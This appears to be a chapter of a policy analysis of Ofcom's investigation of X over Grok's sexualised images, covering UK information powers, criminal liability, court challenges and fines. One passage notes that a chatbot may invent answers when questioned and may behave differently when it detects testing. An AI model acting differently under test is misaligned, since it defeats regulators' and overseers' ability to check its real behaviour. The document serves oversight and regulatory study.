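Ofcom began well. On 5 January 2026 it gave X a short deadline of four days, which X met. Ofcom had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI when it answered a freedom of information request (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026), so it was still near the bottom of the pyramid. It opened the formal investigation on 12 January, a week after first contact. Ofcom had good reason not to spend another month exchanging letters, because images were still appearing and X's answer apparently hadn't satisfied it.

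Ofcom was also right not to begin with a block. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *X under formal UK probe over Grok’s sexualized images* that Ofcom signalled caution about blocking on the day it opened the case. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok within days, but Ofcom would have had to persuade a court that an order was proportionate. Ofcom also hadn't known what Grok did until it investigated, as its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, later told MPs.

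When X restricted Grok's image editing on 14 January, Ofcom welcomed the change but kept the case open, saying it still wanted "answers into what went wrong". This was close to a tit-for-tat response, since Ofcom acknowledged the cooperation without assuming that the fix worked. Nobody can say how much Ofcom contributed to the change, because X was also under pressure from other governments, the press and its users.

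The next sensible step was to check how the product behaved. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) records that Ofcom planned tests for February and March, using accounts and devices under its own control. An audit like this lets a regulator compare the company's description of a fix with what users get. It is particularly useful with a chatbot, whose behaviour can change without any visible change to the product.

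After that, the case slowed. In January, Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X* had quoted Liz Kendall as saying the public and victims would "not accept any delay". Ofcom's next substantial account of its findings came nine months later, on 14 October, and was mostly about a different problem. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), accounts that hadn't been verified as adult could, under specific conditions, still access pornography behind X's age gates. This was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case, and X fixed it immediately when Ofcom raised it.

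Ofcom then dropped the duties to children from the investigation, without deciding whether X had breached them, and said it would concentrate on illegal content. The News International described this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom itself said only that it was still gathering evidence and considering whether it had reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year, but by 2 December, nearly eleven months after opening the case, it had added nothing more to the case record and had not announced a provisional notice.

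Cheshire defended Ofcom's general approach on 20 October. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he gave X as an early example of a company that had changed, and described everything from early engagement to fines as "a continuum of enforcement". He acknowledged that people saw Ofcom as slow and legalistic, and said this was partly because it had spent a year and a half writing codes, without which it couldn't measure companies' compliance. He also said that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week as one of two lawyers facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X.

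Despite these difficulties, Ofcom could probably have moved faster by splitting the case, though a rushed decision that a court overturned would be worse than a late one. Whether X updated its risk assessment before it introduced Grok's image editing is largely a question about documents and dates. Ofcom could have tried to answer that within a few months and, if the evidence supported a breach, issued a provisional notice on that duty alone. It could have kept investigating the harder question of whether X's systems were proportionate separately. X might still have argued over whether an assessment was "suitable and sufficient", but other providers would have seen the case progress.

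### Stepping back down

Responsive regulation also requires the regulator to ease enforcement when a firm improves. If X expects the same treatment whether or not it cooperates, it has little reason to cooperate. Baldwin and Black point out that moving back down the enforcement pyramid is harder than the model suggests, because punishment can damage the relationship that persuasion depends on. Ofcom needs definite steps for easing enforcement, and a company should know in advance what it must do to qualify for each one.

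One option is an undertaking, in which a company promises to do specific things and the regulator holds back some enforcement in return. In Australia, the ACCC can accept written undertakings that a court will enforce. The commitments X gave Ofcom in May 2026 on hate and terrorist content look weaker because they are public promises. If X misses a target, Ofcom would apparently still have to prove that X had breached a duty in the Act before it could penalise X.

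The commitments are at least specific. Ofcom (2026) set them out on 15 May:

- X will review UK reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months.
- It will review at least 85% of them within 48 hours.
- It will withhold access in the UK to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content, if it finds that banned terrorist organisations run them.
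- It will consult experts about its reporting systems.
- It will send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

X gave these commitments outside the Grok case (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). The separation was important because a company shouldn't be able to settle a case about sexual images by promising to review hate speech faster.

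Ofcom announced on 14 October that it had received the first quarterly report. X had met the targets for speed, but Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* notes that Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X took illegal content down. Both can be true because the targets measure how quickly X reviews a report, not whether it makes the right decision. An average can also hide long delays. If X reviewed 90% of reports in two hours, the other 10% could take more than nine days each and X would still meet both targets. Ofcom should ask for the slowest cases as well as the average, and check a random sample of decisions.

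Outside groups can help with this. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the repeated contact which builds cooperation can also make a regulator too sympathetic to the firm. They proposed giving public interest groups access to the regulator's information and a place in negotiations. Ofcom used evidence from groups such as the Antisemitism Policy Trust and Tell MAMA, which monitors anti-Muslim hate. But X has promised its performance data to Ofcom, not to these groups, so they can check the results properly only if Ofcom shares enough detail.

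A regulator can also close part of a case, as Ofcom did in October with X's duties to children. Ofcom kept the right to reopen that part if new information emerged, and saved staff time for the more serious allegations. Since the fault was limited and X fixed it at once, the decision seems reasonable.

In the repeated game, though, a firm that cheats once and is forgiven immediately earns 5 and then 3 in every later round, which is more than it would earn by never cheating. Tit-for-tat avoids this by punishing for one round before forgiving. Ofcom did something similar in September, when it fined a pornography provider £730,000 while announcing that the site was introducing age checks. That company had also ignored an information notice, so the harsher treatment was justified. Even so, small providers may suspect that a large company gets a quiet correction where they would get a fine. Ofcom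 could reduce that suspicion by publishing when X's fault began, how many accounts it affected and why it didn't justify a penalty.

### A sample timetable

The timetable below is for an imaginary social network whose chatbot is producing illegal intimate images. The Act doesn't set these dates, and a complicated case might need longer.

| Time | Ofcom's step | Trigger for moving up | Reason to hold or step down |
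|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Write to the provider's legal contact, demand its risk assessment and ask it to restrict the image tool | No full answer by day 4, or the images continue | The provider restricts the tool and answers fully |
| Day 7 | Open a formal investigation and publish the duties at issue | The provider makes no effective change by day 14 | The provider announces a specific fix |
| Day 14 | Test the service from Ofcom's own accounts | The fault is still there, or the provider's description of the fix was false | Repeated tests find that the fix works |
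| Day 30 | Publish an update; open a separate case on any unanswered information notice | Information is still missing | The provider supplies the missing information |
| Day 90 | Issue a provisional notice on any duty where the evidence is sufficient | The provider's reply doesn't answer the evidence | The evidence is weak, or a minor fault has been fixed; close that part with reasons |
| Day 180 | Issue a confirmation decision, with required steps and a penalty if justified | The provider misses the deadline for a required step | The provider completes the steps; move to quarterly reports |
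| Day 210 | Check compliance; seek a further penalty or prepare a court application | Serious harm continues | Four good quarterly reports, confirmed by Ofcom's tests; end the monitoring |

Ofcom should be able to apply for an interim court order whenever the harm is severe and the provider won't stop it. It should also be able to escalate early if a trigger occurs before its scheduled date. In May 2026 Ofcom widened its investigation of the pornography site XGroovy over an alleged failure to comply with an information notice. It had reissued that notice in March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications expanded investigation into XGroovy* (2026). A fixed trigger might have shortened the two-month gap.

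Every trigger in the table is something Ofcom can verify, such as a missing document or a failed test, and none depends on what the company or its chatbot says about Ofcom. The dates can't be completely rigid, because under English law a public body should consider the circumstances of each case and not follow a policy blindly. If Ofcom needs more time, it should publish a new date, with reasons, before the old one passes.

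## Forcing a silent provider to answer

Ofcom can test a chatbot from outside, but only the company can show who wrote the chatbot's instructions, what internal safety tests found and how many people complained. X answered Ofcom's first letter about Grok on time, but other providers have ignored Ofcom completely. Even an on-time reply can contain very little information.

Sections 100 to 107 and Schedule 12 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* give Ofcom several powers for this situation. The table lists them in the order Ofcom would probably use them.

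| Power | Legal test | Time | If the recipient refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice (section 100) | Ofcom needs the information for its online safety work, and the demand is proportionate | Ofcom sets the deadline; at least 7 days for a live demonstration | A fine or an order to comply; sometimes prosecution |
| Naming a senior manager (section 103) | The notice goes to a company that provides a regulated service | Same deadline as the notice | Same as for the rest of the notice |
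| Report by a "skilled person", an outside expert (section 104) | Ofcom considers it necessary to assess a possible breach, or the risk of one | No fixed period | A fine or an order to comply |
| Interview (section 106) | Ofcom is already investigating a possible breach | Usually at least 7 days' notice | The individual commits an offence, punishable by a fine |
| Entry without a warrant (Schedule 12) | The provider uses the premises for the service, and Ofcom needs to enter to do its work | At least 7 days' notice | A fine, prosecution or a warrant |
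| Audit (Schedule 12) | Ofcom wants to assess compliance, or the risk of a breach | At least 28 days' notice | A fine, prosecution or a warrant |
| Entry with a warrant (Schedule 12) | A magistrate accepts that there are grounds to suspect a breach and that relevant evidence is on the premises, and one further condition applies | No notice needed; Ofcom must use the warrant within a month | Ofcom may use reasonable force; obstruction is an offence |

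### The information notice

Ofcom can issue a section 100 notice without suspecting a breach, because it can demand information simply to decide whether to use one of its powers. It can't demand legally privileged material, such as confidential advice from a company's lawyers.

Ofcom can send a notice to the provider, to a former provider, or to anyone else who appears to have the information. If X's provider replied that it didn't hold Grok's system prompt, for example, Ofcom could ask xAI for it as part of the X case.

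Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) explains how Ofcom uses its power to demand information. Ofcom normally sends a draft notice first, so the company can comment on the wording and the deadline. It may skip the draft in an investigation if it fears that someone will destroy documents. The law treats an emailed notice as served 48 hours after Ofcom sends it, unless someone proves otherwise, so service does not depend on the company acknowledging the email. The notice can cover documents held abroad. Ofcom will extend the deadline only for a good reason, such as the unexpected absence of a key employee.

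A notice can also require the company to create information, for instance by running a test that Ofcom has designed. Ofcom can insist on watching the test live, usually through a screen-sharing call, while the company's staff operate the system. For a foreign company with no British premises, this may be the only way Ofcom can see the system working from the inside.

### Naming a senior manager

Ofcom can use the notice to require the provider to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure the company complies. The provider must tell that person, and Ofcom normally asks for proof that it has. Ofcom's decision to include this requirement depends partly on the company's record of answering earlier requests.

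The requirement to name a manager is meant to give someone inside the company a personal reason to get the answer right, since a named manager can commit an offence if the company doesn't comply. But the company names the manager in its response, so if it never responds, no manager is liable under this part of the Act. The requirement is therefore more useful against a company that replies evasively than against one that doesn't reply.

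The company also chooses which senior manager to name. Ofcom can approve or reject a skilled person, but under section 103 the company need only name someone "the provider considers to be a senior manager". It could pick a manager who lives abroad to limit its exposure.

### Experts, interviews and inspections

A skilled person's report is useful when a provider's answers are too technical for Ofcom to check, or when Ofcom doesn't trust them. The provider pays the expert who writes the report. Its current and former staff, its contractors and other internet companies must give the expert reasonable help. In the X case, an expert could examine how Grok filters requests for images and ask xAI's engineers to explain it. Refusing to help can lead to a fine, but it isn't one of the Act's information offences.

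Once Ofcom has opened an investigation, section 105 requires the provider to cooperate fully, and section 106 lets Ofcom summon current and former officers and employees. Former staff may be the most valuable witnesses, because they know what happened and no longer depend on the company for a salary. Ofcom can summon people who live abroad and may interview them by video. Section 120 should make people more willing to talk, because it normally stops prosecutors from using a person's compelled answers against them, except in a case about lying.

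Inspections are for serious cases, and Ofcom says it doesn't expect to carry them out often. Its staff can't enter homes, and an audit or a visit gives access only to premises in the UK. To get a warrant, Ofcom has to meet one further condition, such as that the company has already refused entry, that the matter is urgent, or that giving notice would defeat the purpose. Officers with a warrant can seize documents and equipment. These powers would be a real threat to a company with engineers in London, but they would have almost no effect on a website run from another country.

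### What to ask a chatbot company

In a good notice, the regulator asks for things that exist and that someone can check. The notice below is for an imaginary social network with a chatbot called Exa.

> **To Example AI Ltd, provider of Example Social:** This is a notice under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023. We are investigating whether you took proportionate steps to stop people using Exa to make and share illegal intimate images. We need the information below, covering 1 December to 31 January, to decide whether you assessed that risk and acted on it. By 5pm on 16 March, send us (1) every system prompt and persona instruction that Exa used on Example Social, as plain text, with the times at which each went live and ended; (2) the change history for those instructions, showing who wrote and who approved each change, and the reason they recorded; and (3) any instructions or software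 that rewrite a user's request before the image model receives it, with 200 randomly chosen requests in their original and rewritten forms, without users' names or any images. By 5pm on 30 March, send us (4) the results of every safety test involving sexual images, including failed tests, with the date, model version and prompts; (5) the number of complaints you received each week about sexual images of real people, how many images you removed, and your median and slowest response times; (6) the name and job title of whoever approved Exa's persona, with any document they considered about its effect on safety; and (7) the name of a senior manager who can ensure that you comply with this notice. You must inform that manager and give them a copy. If you do not hold an item, tell us who does and describe your search. You need not send legally privileged material. If you do not answer fully, accurately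 and on time, we can fine you. Failing to comply, giving false information and destroying documents can also be crimes, and the manager you name may be personally liable.

The notice has two deadlines because a company can copy its prompts in a day but may need longer to collect its complaint figures. The third item covers the kind of hidden rewriting that Jess Asato has accused xAI of.

The question about the persona is the easiest to challenge, because rudeness breaches no duty. Ofcom has a reason to ask it if the instructions that created the persona may also have made the chatbot more willing to produce illegal images, for example by telling it never to refuse a request. The notice should give that reason and not mention jokes about Ofcom.

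A chatbot usually can't see the company's change log or complaints database, but it may still answer confidently if a regulator questions it instead of the company. Even when it repeats its system prompt correctly, the answer doesn't show who approved the prompt or what the prompt was a month earlier. The wording of the question can also shape the answer, as it did with Grok's "apology" in January.

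The more important difference is that a company answering a notice has a legal duty to be accurate, and commits an offence if it knowingly or recklessly gives false information. Nobody at the company commits that offence merely because its chatbot makes something up in reply to an official's question. Ofcom should test the chatbot to find out how it behaves, but those tests can't establish what the company knew. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so Ofcom should ask for records of real use as well.

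### The High Court challenge

Ofcom's power to demand information has already survived one serious challenge. In February 2026 it sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X as part of its general work on the new regime, separately from the Grok investigation. It asked for six kinds of information, including user numbers and how many UK users had appealed against moderation decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, adds that Ofcom asked how many posts the companies had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content.

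The companies took Ofcom to court. X called its notice "the most burdensome information request" it had received from any regulator and said complying would cost millions of pounds. Meta complained that Ofcom wanted detailed information about seven of its services without a clearly defined purpose. Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the new rules were working, and that it had already narrowed the request.

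On 30 October the High Court ruled for Ofcom in *R (Meta Platforms Inc) v Office of Communications* [2026] EWHC 2779 (Admin). *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) called the case the first legal test of the power. The companies raised five grounds, though not every company relied on all five. *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) explains two of the grounds in detail.

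The companies argued, as one ground, that Ofcom had used the wrong power. The Act has a separate system under which large platforms must publish transparency reports. That system covers less information than Ofcom had asked for, and Ofcom couldn't have used it until June 2026. The companies said Ofcom was using section 100 to avoid those limits. The court accepted that a public body can't use a general power to avoid the safeguards on a more specific one, but held that Ofcom hadn't done this. Transparency reports exist to inform the public, while Ofcom wanted this data for its own work and might not be allowed to publish it. The judges considered the argument so weak that they refused permission to bring it.

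TikTok also argued that Ofcom had made up its mind in advance. It said Ofcom had wanted an in-house database since at least late 2024 and had then looked for a legal justification, "working in reverse". The test is whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that the decision-maker's mind was closed. The court thought Ofcom may well have been inclined to ask for the data, but a regulator can lawfully start with an inclination. Ofcom had also consulted the companies before issuing the notices, which suggested that it was still willing to change its mind.

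The court also rejected the complaint about cost. According to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*, the companies failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reported that Meta was disappointed and that TikTok was considering the judgment. Neither had announced an appeal, and X didn't immediately comment.

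The ruling helps a notice like the sample above, which should be easier to defend than a broad demand for moderation data because it covers one product over two months and has an obvious purpose. The case also suggests that sending a draft is worth the delay, since Ofcom's willingness to consult helped it in court. But the judgment came about eight months after the notices, and a company that only wants to delay may consider that a success even if it loses.

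### X's answers in Australia

X had already been through a longer dispute of this kind in Australia. In February 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent Twitter a legal notice asking how it dealt with child sexual exploitation. The company left some questions unanswered and gave incomplete or inaccurate answers to others. It didn't properly explain how quickly it responded to reports of such material, which tools it used to find the material, or how it looked for abuse in livestreams.

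In October 2023 the Commissioner issued an infringement notice for A$610,500. X didn't pay. It went to court and argued that X Corp had no duty to answer the original notice, because the notice was addressed to Twitter Inc, which had ceased to exist when it merged into X Corp in March 2023.

The Federal Court rejected the argument in October 2024, holding that the duty had passed to X Corp in the merger, and the Full Court dismissed X's appeal on 31 July 2025. The rulings didn't make X pay the penalty, because an Australian infringement notice only lets a company pay to avoid a court case. If the company declines, the regulator has to ask a court to impose a penalty. The Commissioner had started a separate case for the penalty in December 2023, and it was still undecided when X lost its appeal, nearly two and a half years after the first questions.

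The merger argument could easily come up again because the companies behind Grok have changed their names and owners so often. The British Act partly deals with this by letting Ofcom send a notice to a company that used to provide a service. Ofcom should still check the company register on the day it sends a notice, and address it to every company that might have the information.

Australia's experience also shows why Ofcom should treat a bad answer as a breach in its own right. The Commissioner could easily prove the failure by pointing to specific blank boxes. If a regulator asks a general question such as "What do you do to keep users safe?", a company can send several pages of reassuring text, and the regulator then has to argue about whether that counts as an answer.

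### When withholding information becomes a crime

The Act treats lying to Ofcom more seriously than ignoring it. Under section 109, a provider that fails to comply with an information notice commits an offence punishable only by a fine. The maximum rises to two years in prison if someone:

- gives false information, knowing that it is false or not caring whether it is true;
- encrypts information so that Ofcom can't understand it;
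- destroys, hides or alters information to keep it from Ofcom.

A company can't go to prison, so the longer sentences matter mainly to individuals. A provider charged with failing to comply has a defence if it couldn't reasonably have met the deadline and has since done everything it reasonably could to comply.

Section 109 applies only to a company that provides the service the notice is about. If xAI didn't answer a notice about X, Ofcom could fine it but couldn't prosecute it under that section. Ofcom could prosecute xAI for ignoring a notice about the standalone Grok, as long as the Act covered that service.

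Prosecuting a company for not answering is slow. Ofcom says it must first issue a confirmation decision ordering the company to comply, then wait for the deadline in that decision to pass. It also can't prosecute a company for a failure it has already fined. So when Ofcom fined the message board 4chan for ignoring a notice, it gave up the chance to prosecute 4chan for that.

Ofcom can prosecute lying or destroying evidence without waiting for a confirmation decision, though here too a fine rules out a prosecution for the same conduct.

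When a provider simply ignores a notice from Ofcom, a fine from the regulator will usually be a better choice than prosecution. A criminal court would also impose a fine, but only after Ofcom had proved its case beyond reasonable doubt. However, prosecution allows the court to order the convicted company to answer the notice, and it keeps open the possibility of charging a manager.

### When managers are personally liable

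Section 110 makes a named senior manager liable if the company commits an information offence and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager's penalty depends on the company's offence. It is a fine if the company ignored a notice, and can be up to two years in prison if the company lied or destroyed evidence. A manager who didn't know the company had named them has a defence.

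A manager can therefore protect themselves by doing the job properly. If the head of safety asks the engineers for the system prompts, follows up and warns the board in writing, a court would probably find that the head of safety took reasonable steps, even if the owner then refused to send the regulator anything.

The owner or director who gave that order could be liable under section 202. It covers directors, managers and other officers if the company committed the offence with their "consent or connivance" or because of their neglect, whether or not the company has named them. This is the more useful provision against a company that never replies, but Ofcom would have to prove what the person knew or neglected, and the company holds most of the evidence.

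Once Ofcom has fined a company for an information offence, it can't prosecute the named manager for failing to prevent that offence. To hold a manager responsible, Ofcom has to forgo the fine, which is easier to impose, and bring a slower criminal case. Managers' lawyers will therefore probably tell their clients that prosecution for mere silence is unlikely. The threat is more believable where Ofcom has evidence of lying or shredded documents, because these offences are more serious and Ofcom has a stronger reason to prosecute.

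### Ignoring an order to fix the service

Section 138 of the Act creates a different offence, for failing to fix the service. A provider that ignores the steps required by a confirmation decision usually risks another fine or a court application. It commits a crime only if it has no reasonable excuse and the steps relate to child sexual exploitation and abuse material or to certain duties to protect children. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and officers can again be liable for their consent, connivance or neglect.

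Suppose Ofcom found that X had failed to deal with sexual pictures Grok had made of children and of women who hadn't consented. Ofcom could order X to improve its systems for both. If X did nothing, only the failure over the children's pictures could be a crime under section 138, so the offence would leave out much of the harm that started the case.

The difference also affects how Ofcom should write its decisions. If Ofcom just told X to "improve its handling of illegal images", a prosecutor might struggle to show which part of the decision carried criminal liability. Ofcom should list the steps that concern children separately and give each one a deadline.

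### Managers who live abroad

Ofcom can send an interview notice to someone in California, and ignoring it is an offence under the Act, but the penalty is hard to enforce. British police can't arrest a person in the US, and the US-UK extradition treaty covers only conduct that both countries treat as a crime, with a possible sentence of at least a year in prison. Ignoring an information notice or an interview request carries only a fine in the UK, so neither would qualify. Lying to Ofcom carries a long enough sentence in the UK, but prosecutors would also have to find a matching American offence, and an American court might see the case as an attack on free speech.

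A prosecution could still inconvenience an executive, who might have to avoid travelling to the UK, tell future employers about a conviction or explain the case to investors. This would worry a professional manager who visits London often, but might not worry an owner who enjoys the fight and can run the company from Texas.

Staff in the UK are much easier to reach, but they may not have made the decisions. A British policy manager, for example, may never have seen Grok's system prompt. Ofcom should be wary of putting most of the pressure on local staff, because that would be unfair and probably wouldn't produce the documents. It would do better to interview them as witnesses and ask who had the authority.

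### Criminal cases in France

French prosecutors have gone further against individuals than Ofcom can easily go. Police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later investigating judges placed him under formal investigation on suspicion of several offences, including complicity in crimes committed through Telegram and refusing to give the authorities information they needed. They released him on bail of €5 million, but he had to report to the police twice a week and couldn't leave France. In March 2025 the judges let him leave the country temporarily.

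Telegram changed its conduct quickly. In September 2024 it announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. By its own figures, it met 14 requests from the US authorities in the first nine months of 2024, and 900 over the whole year. In December it joined a programme run by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to help it find child sexual abuse images.

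The timing makes it very likely that the arrest contributed, although Durov said that Telegram could already disclose such data before his arrest and that the French authorities could have used its official contact in the EU. Some of the increase may have come from police forces in other countries sending more requests after learning that Telegram was now answering.

The French case against X began with complaints that the company had manipulated its algorithm. In July 2025 X refused to give investigators access to its recommendation algorithm and data about users' posts, and called the investigation politically motivated. Prosecutors later expanded the case to include Grok's posts denying the Holocaust, and then its sexualised images. On 3 February 2026 they searched X's Paris office and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. X denied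 wrongdoing and called the search politically motivated.

X announced restrictions on Grok's image editing on 14 January, after other countries had acted and nearly three weeks before the search. The search therefore can't have caused the restrictions, though the French investigation may have added to the pressure.

The main difference between the cases is probably where the two men were. Durov is a French citizen who flew to France, where judges could stop him from leaving. Musk lives in the US and can post about a summons instead of appearing. Telegram could also give way more easily, because it could answer police requests without changing much that ordinary users would notice. French investigators wanted to see how X decides what people read, which X regards as both a trade secret and a matter of free speech.

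Two cases are too few to show how well arrests work, and there are good reasons to be cautious about copying the French approach. Durov lost his freedom to travel without having been convicted of anything, and a government that disliked a platform's politics could use the same methods. The British rules are slower, but they require Ofcom to identify the unanswered question and, if the company has simply not replied, to give it another chance to answer before prosecuting anyone.

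## Setting and collecting a fine

Ofcom decides whether a provider broke the law and how much to fine it. It can do this without arresting anyone, going to a criminal court or getting a reply from the company. Collecting the money is much harder, and by October 2026 Ofcom had received less than 2% of the total it had imposed in fines under the Act.

### From provisional notice to penalty

Ofcom starts by issuing a provisional notice of contravention. To do this under section 130 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it needs "reasonable grounds for believing" that the company has failed in a duty. The notice must name the duty and give Ofcom's reasons. If Ofcom wants to impose a fine, the notice must also state the proposed amount, the reasons for it, and anything Ofcom thinks makes the breach more or less serious. The company can then reply by a deadline that Ofcom sets.

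After the deadline, Ofcom must decide whether it is "satisfied" that the breach happened, which is a higher standard than having reasonable grounds. If it is satisfied, it can issue a confirmation decision that requires the company to take steps, imposes a penalty, or both. It can do this even if the company never replies. The company gets at least 28 days to pay a single fine and can appeal to a tribunal.

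A penalty can be a single amount, a daily amount, or both. A daily penalty applies only to a continuing breach, and starts only if the company misses the deadline for fixing it. Ofcom can fine a company separately for each duty it has broken, but can impose only one single-amount fine per duty for the period the notice covers. If the breach continues after that period, Ofcom can send a new provisional notice about the later months.

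The final fine normally can't be higher than the figure in Ofcom's provisional notice. Suppose Ofcom proposes £200,000, and the company's reply reveals that managers had known about the fault for a year. To raise the fine to £500,000, Ofcom would have to withdraw the notice and start again. It therefore has a reason to propose the highest figure it can justify at the outset, and a company can usually treat that figure as the worst case.

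### The cap

The maximum fine for a provider is £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The £18 million maximum therefore applies to providers with qualifying worldwide revenue below £180 million.

| Qualifying worldwide revenue | 10% of revenue | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 million | £4 million | £18 million | 45% |
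| £180 million | £18 million | £18 million | 10% |
| £3 billion | £300 million | £300 million | 10% |

The maximum is therefore much larger relative to revenue for a small company, and a site that earns £1 million a year could in theory owe £18 million. But the Act also requires every penalty to be "appropriate" and "proportionate to the failure", so Ofcom couldn't defend fining a tiny company £18 million for a missing document. If one decision includes both a single fine and a daily penalty, the cap applies to the total.

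The law firm Wiggin (2025) explains that qualifying worldwide revenue covers only revenue, from anywhere in the world, from the parts of a regulated service where people may encounter user-generated content, search results or the provider's own pornography. If a company earns £2 billion from those parts and £1 billion from selling phones, its fine is capped at 10% of the £2 billion, or £200 million. If the company and Ofcom disagree about its qualifying revenue, Ofcom's figure applies.

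Ofcom can sometimes hold other companies in a provider's group jointly liable, and the 10% cap is then based on the whole group's qualifying revenue. For X, that group includes SpaceX, though revenue from rocket launches probably wouldn't count because it is unrelated to a regulated service. Fines on a company that doesn't provide the service in question are capped at £18 million, unless Ofcom makes it jointly liable. The £18 million cap would apply to xAI if it ignored an information notice about X.

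### Meta's challenge to the revenue measure

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has asked the High Court to limit how Ofcom counts revenue, in a case that isn't about any particular fine. 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights to give evidence in landmark Meta case in the UK* puts Meta's revenue last year at more than $200 billion. If nearly all of that qualified, the maximum fine would be around $20 billion.

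SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025) explains that the same measure also determines the annual fees that fund Ofcom's online safety work. The fees are roughly 0.02% to 0.03% of qualifying revenue. A company with £3 billion in qualifying revenue would pay between £600,000 and £900,000 a year, while its maximum fine would be £300 million.

*Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Meta's argument that fees and penalties should reflect the regulated services in the countries where they operate. Meta says basing them on UK revenue would still allow substantial fines. It also complains that companies like it would bear most of Ofcom's costs, although the Act covers many other services. Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* quotes Meta's claim that Ofcom had given itself the power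 to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude".

Ofcom replied that the rules set only the maximum fine, not what a company will be fined. That is true, but the maximum still matters to a company deciding whether to comply. Suppose a provider has £3 billion in qualifying revenue and earns 5% of it in the UK. On Ofcom's measure, its cap is £300 million. On a UK-only measure, 10% of its £150 million in UK revenue would be £15 million, so the cap would be £18 million, the lowest it can be.

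Meta's position has some merit, because a British regulator would be using money earned in Brazil or Japan to set the maximum fine for harm in Britain. But the Act uses the word "worldwide", which makes a UK-only reading difficult to defend, and a fine based on British revenue alone might have little effect on a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. Stanciuc quotes the media law lecturer Alexandros Antoniou, who thinks Meta's broadest challenge would be hard to sustain.

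Meta's second, narrower complaint is about how Ofcom calculates fines when two or more providers with the same owner are jointly liable, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Challenges UK Regulator Over Online Safety Fees, Fines* (2026). A ruling on this could also matter to X and xAI, which share an owner.

On 6 March 2026 the court gave Meta permission to bring the case, and it later moved the hearing from November to 13 and 14 October, according to the High Court's *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom* (2026). Hickie's *Ruth Kennedy and Rupert Paines in Online Safety Act JR* (2026) names the judges as Sir Mark Warby and Mr Justice Nicklin. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, and a technology trade association intervened, and 5Rights, a children's rights group, intervened in support of Ofcom. InternetUA's *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора* (2026) reported that the ruling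 was still pending on 1 November, and the court had apparently not given judgment by early December.

### How Ofcom chooses the amount

The Act says little about how to get from the cap to an actual fine. Ofcom must consider the company's reply, the effects of the breach, and any steps the company has taken to comply or repair the damage. Its published Penalty Guidelines supply most of the detail. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* describes deterrence as their central objective and lists the other main considerations:

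- how serious the breach was and how long it lasted;
- how much harm it caused;
- what the company gained from it;
- whether the company took steps to prevent it;
- whether it was deliberate or reckless, including whether senior managers knew;
- whether the company has broken the rules before;
- how far it cooperated with Ofcom;
- what Ofcom did in earlier cases.

A smaller service does not necessarily receive a smaller fine. Ofcom gave fixed fines of £20,000 each to 4chan and to an image-hosting site called Im.ge. It estimated that 4chan had hundreds of thousands of monthly UK users, while Im.ge had 855. But child protection organisations had found child sexual abuse material on Im.ge, and Ofcom emphasised that risk in its decision.

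Non-cooperation can increase a fine. Ofcom treated persistent failure to engage as an important aggravating factor against both 4chan and AVS, the pornography provider it fined £1 million. It also criticised Itai Tech, which runs the nudification site, for answering late. Itai's fine for missing age checks was still fairly low, at £50,000, probably partly because it had blocked UK visitors soon after the investigation opened. Kick, another provider without proper age checks, was fined £800,000.

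If Ofcom is already fining a company for ignoring an information notice, it shouldn't also treat that failure to answer as making the breach more serious. It could reasonably treat the breach as more serious if the company had also ignored the draft notice, two reminders and an offer to meet. A company can defend its case and still cooperate. One that answers every question on time while insisting that it did nothing wrong is cooperating, and so is one that challenges Ofcom's powers in court.

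Mockery isn't among the factors for setting a fine. Ofcom would have trouble adding it, because a fine must be proportionate to the failure, and mocking the regulator doesn't make a missing age check more harmful to children.

A company's statements can still be evidence about a factor on the list. If a chief executive posts "We got Ofcom's letter and we'll never install age checks", the post helps to show that the breach is deliberate. A joke about Ofcom in the same post wouldn't strengthen that evidence, so the joke shouldn't increase the fine.

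### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will compare what it gains by breaking the rules with what it expects to lose. Let *p* be the probability that Ofcom detects the breach and completes a case, *c* the probability that it then collects the fine, *F* the size of the fine, and *G* the company's gain from not complying. The fine deters the company if

*p* × *c* × *F* > *G*.

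Suppose a site saves £300,000 by skipping age checks and thinks there is a 50% chance that Ofcom will fine it. The fine needed to deter the site depends heavily on how likely Ofcom is to collect it.

| Chance that Ofcom collects | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than £667,000 |
| 50% | More than £1.2 million |
| 10% | More than £6 million |
| 2% | More than £30 million |

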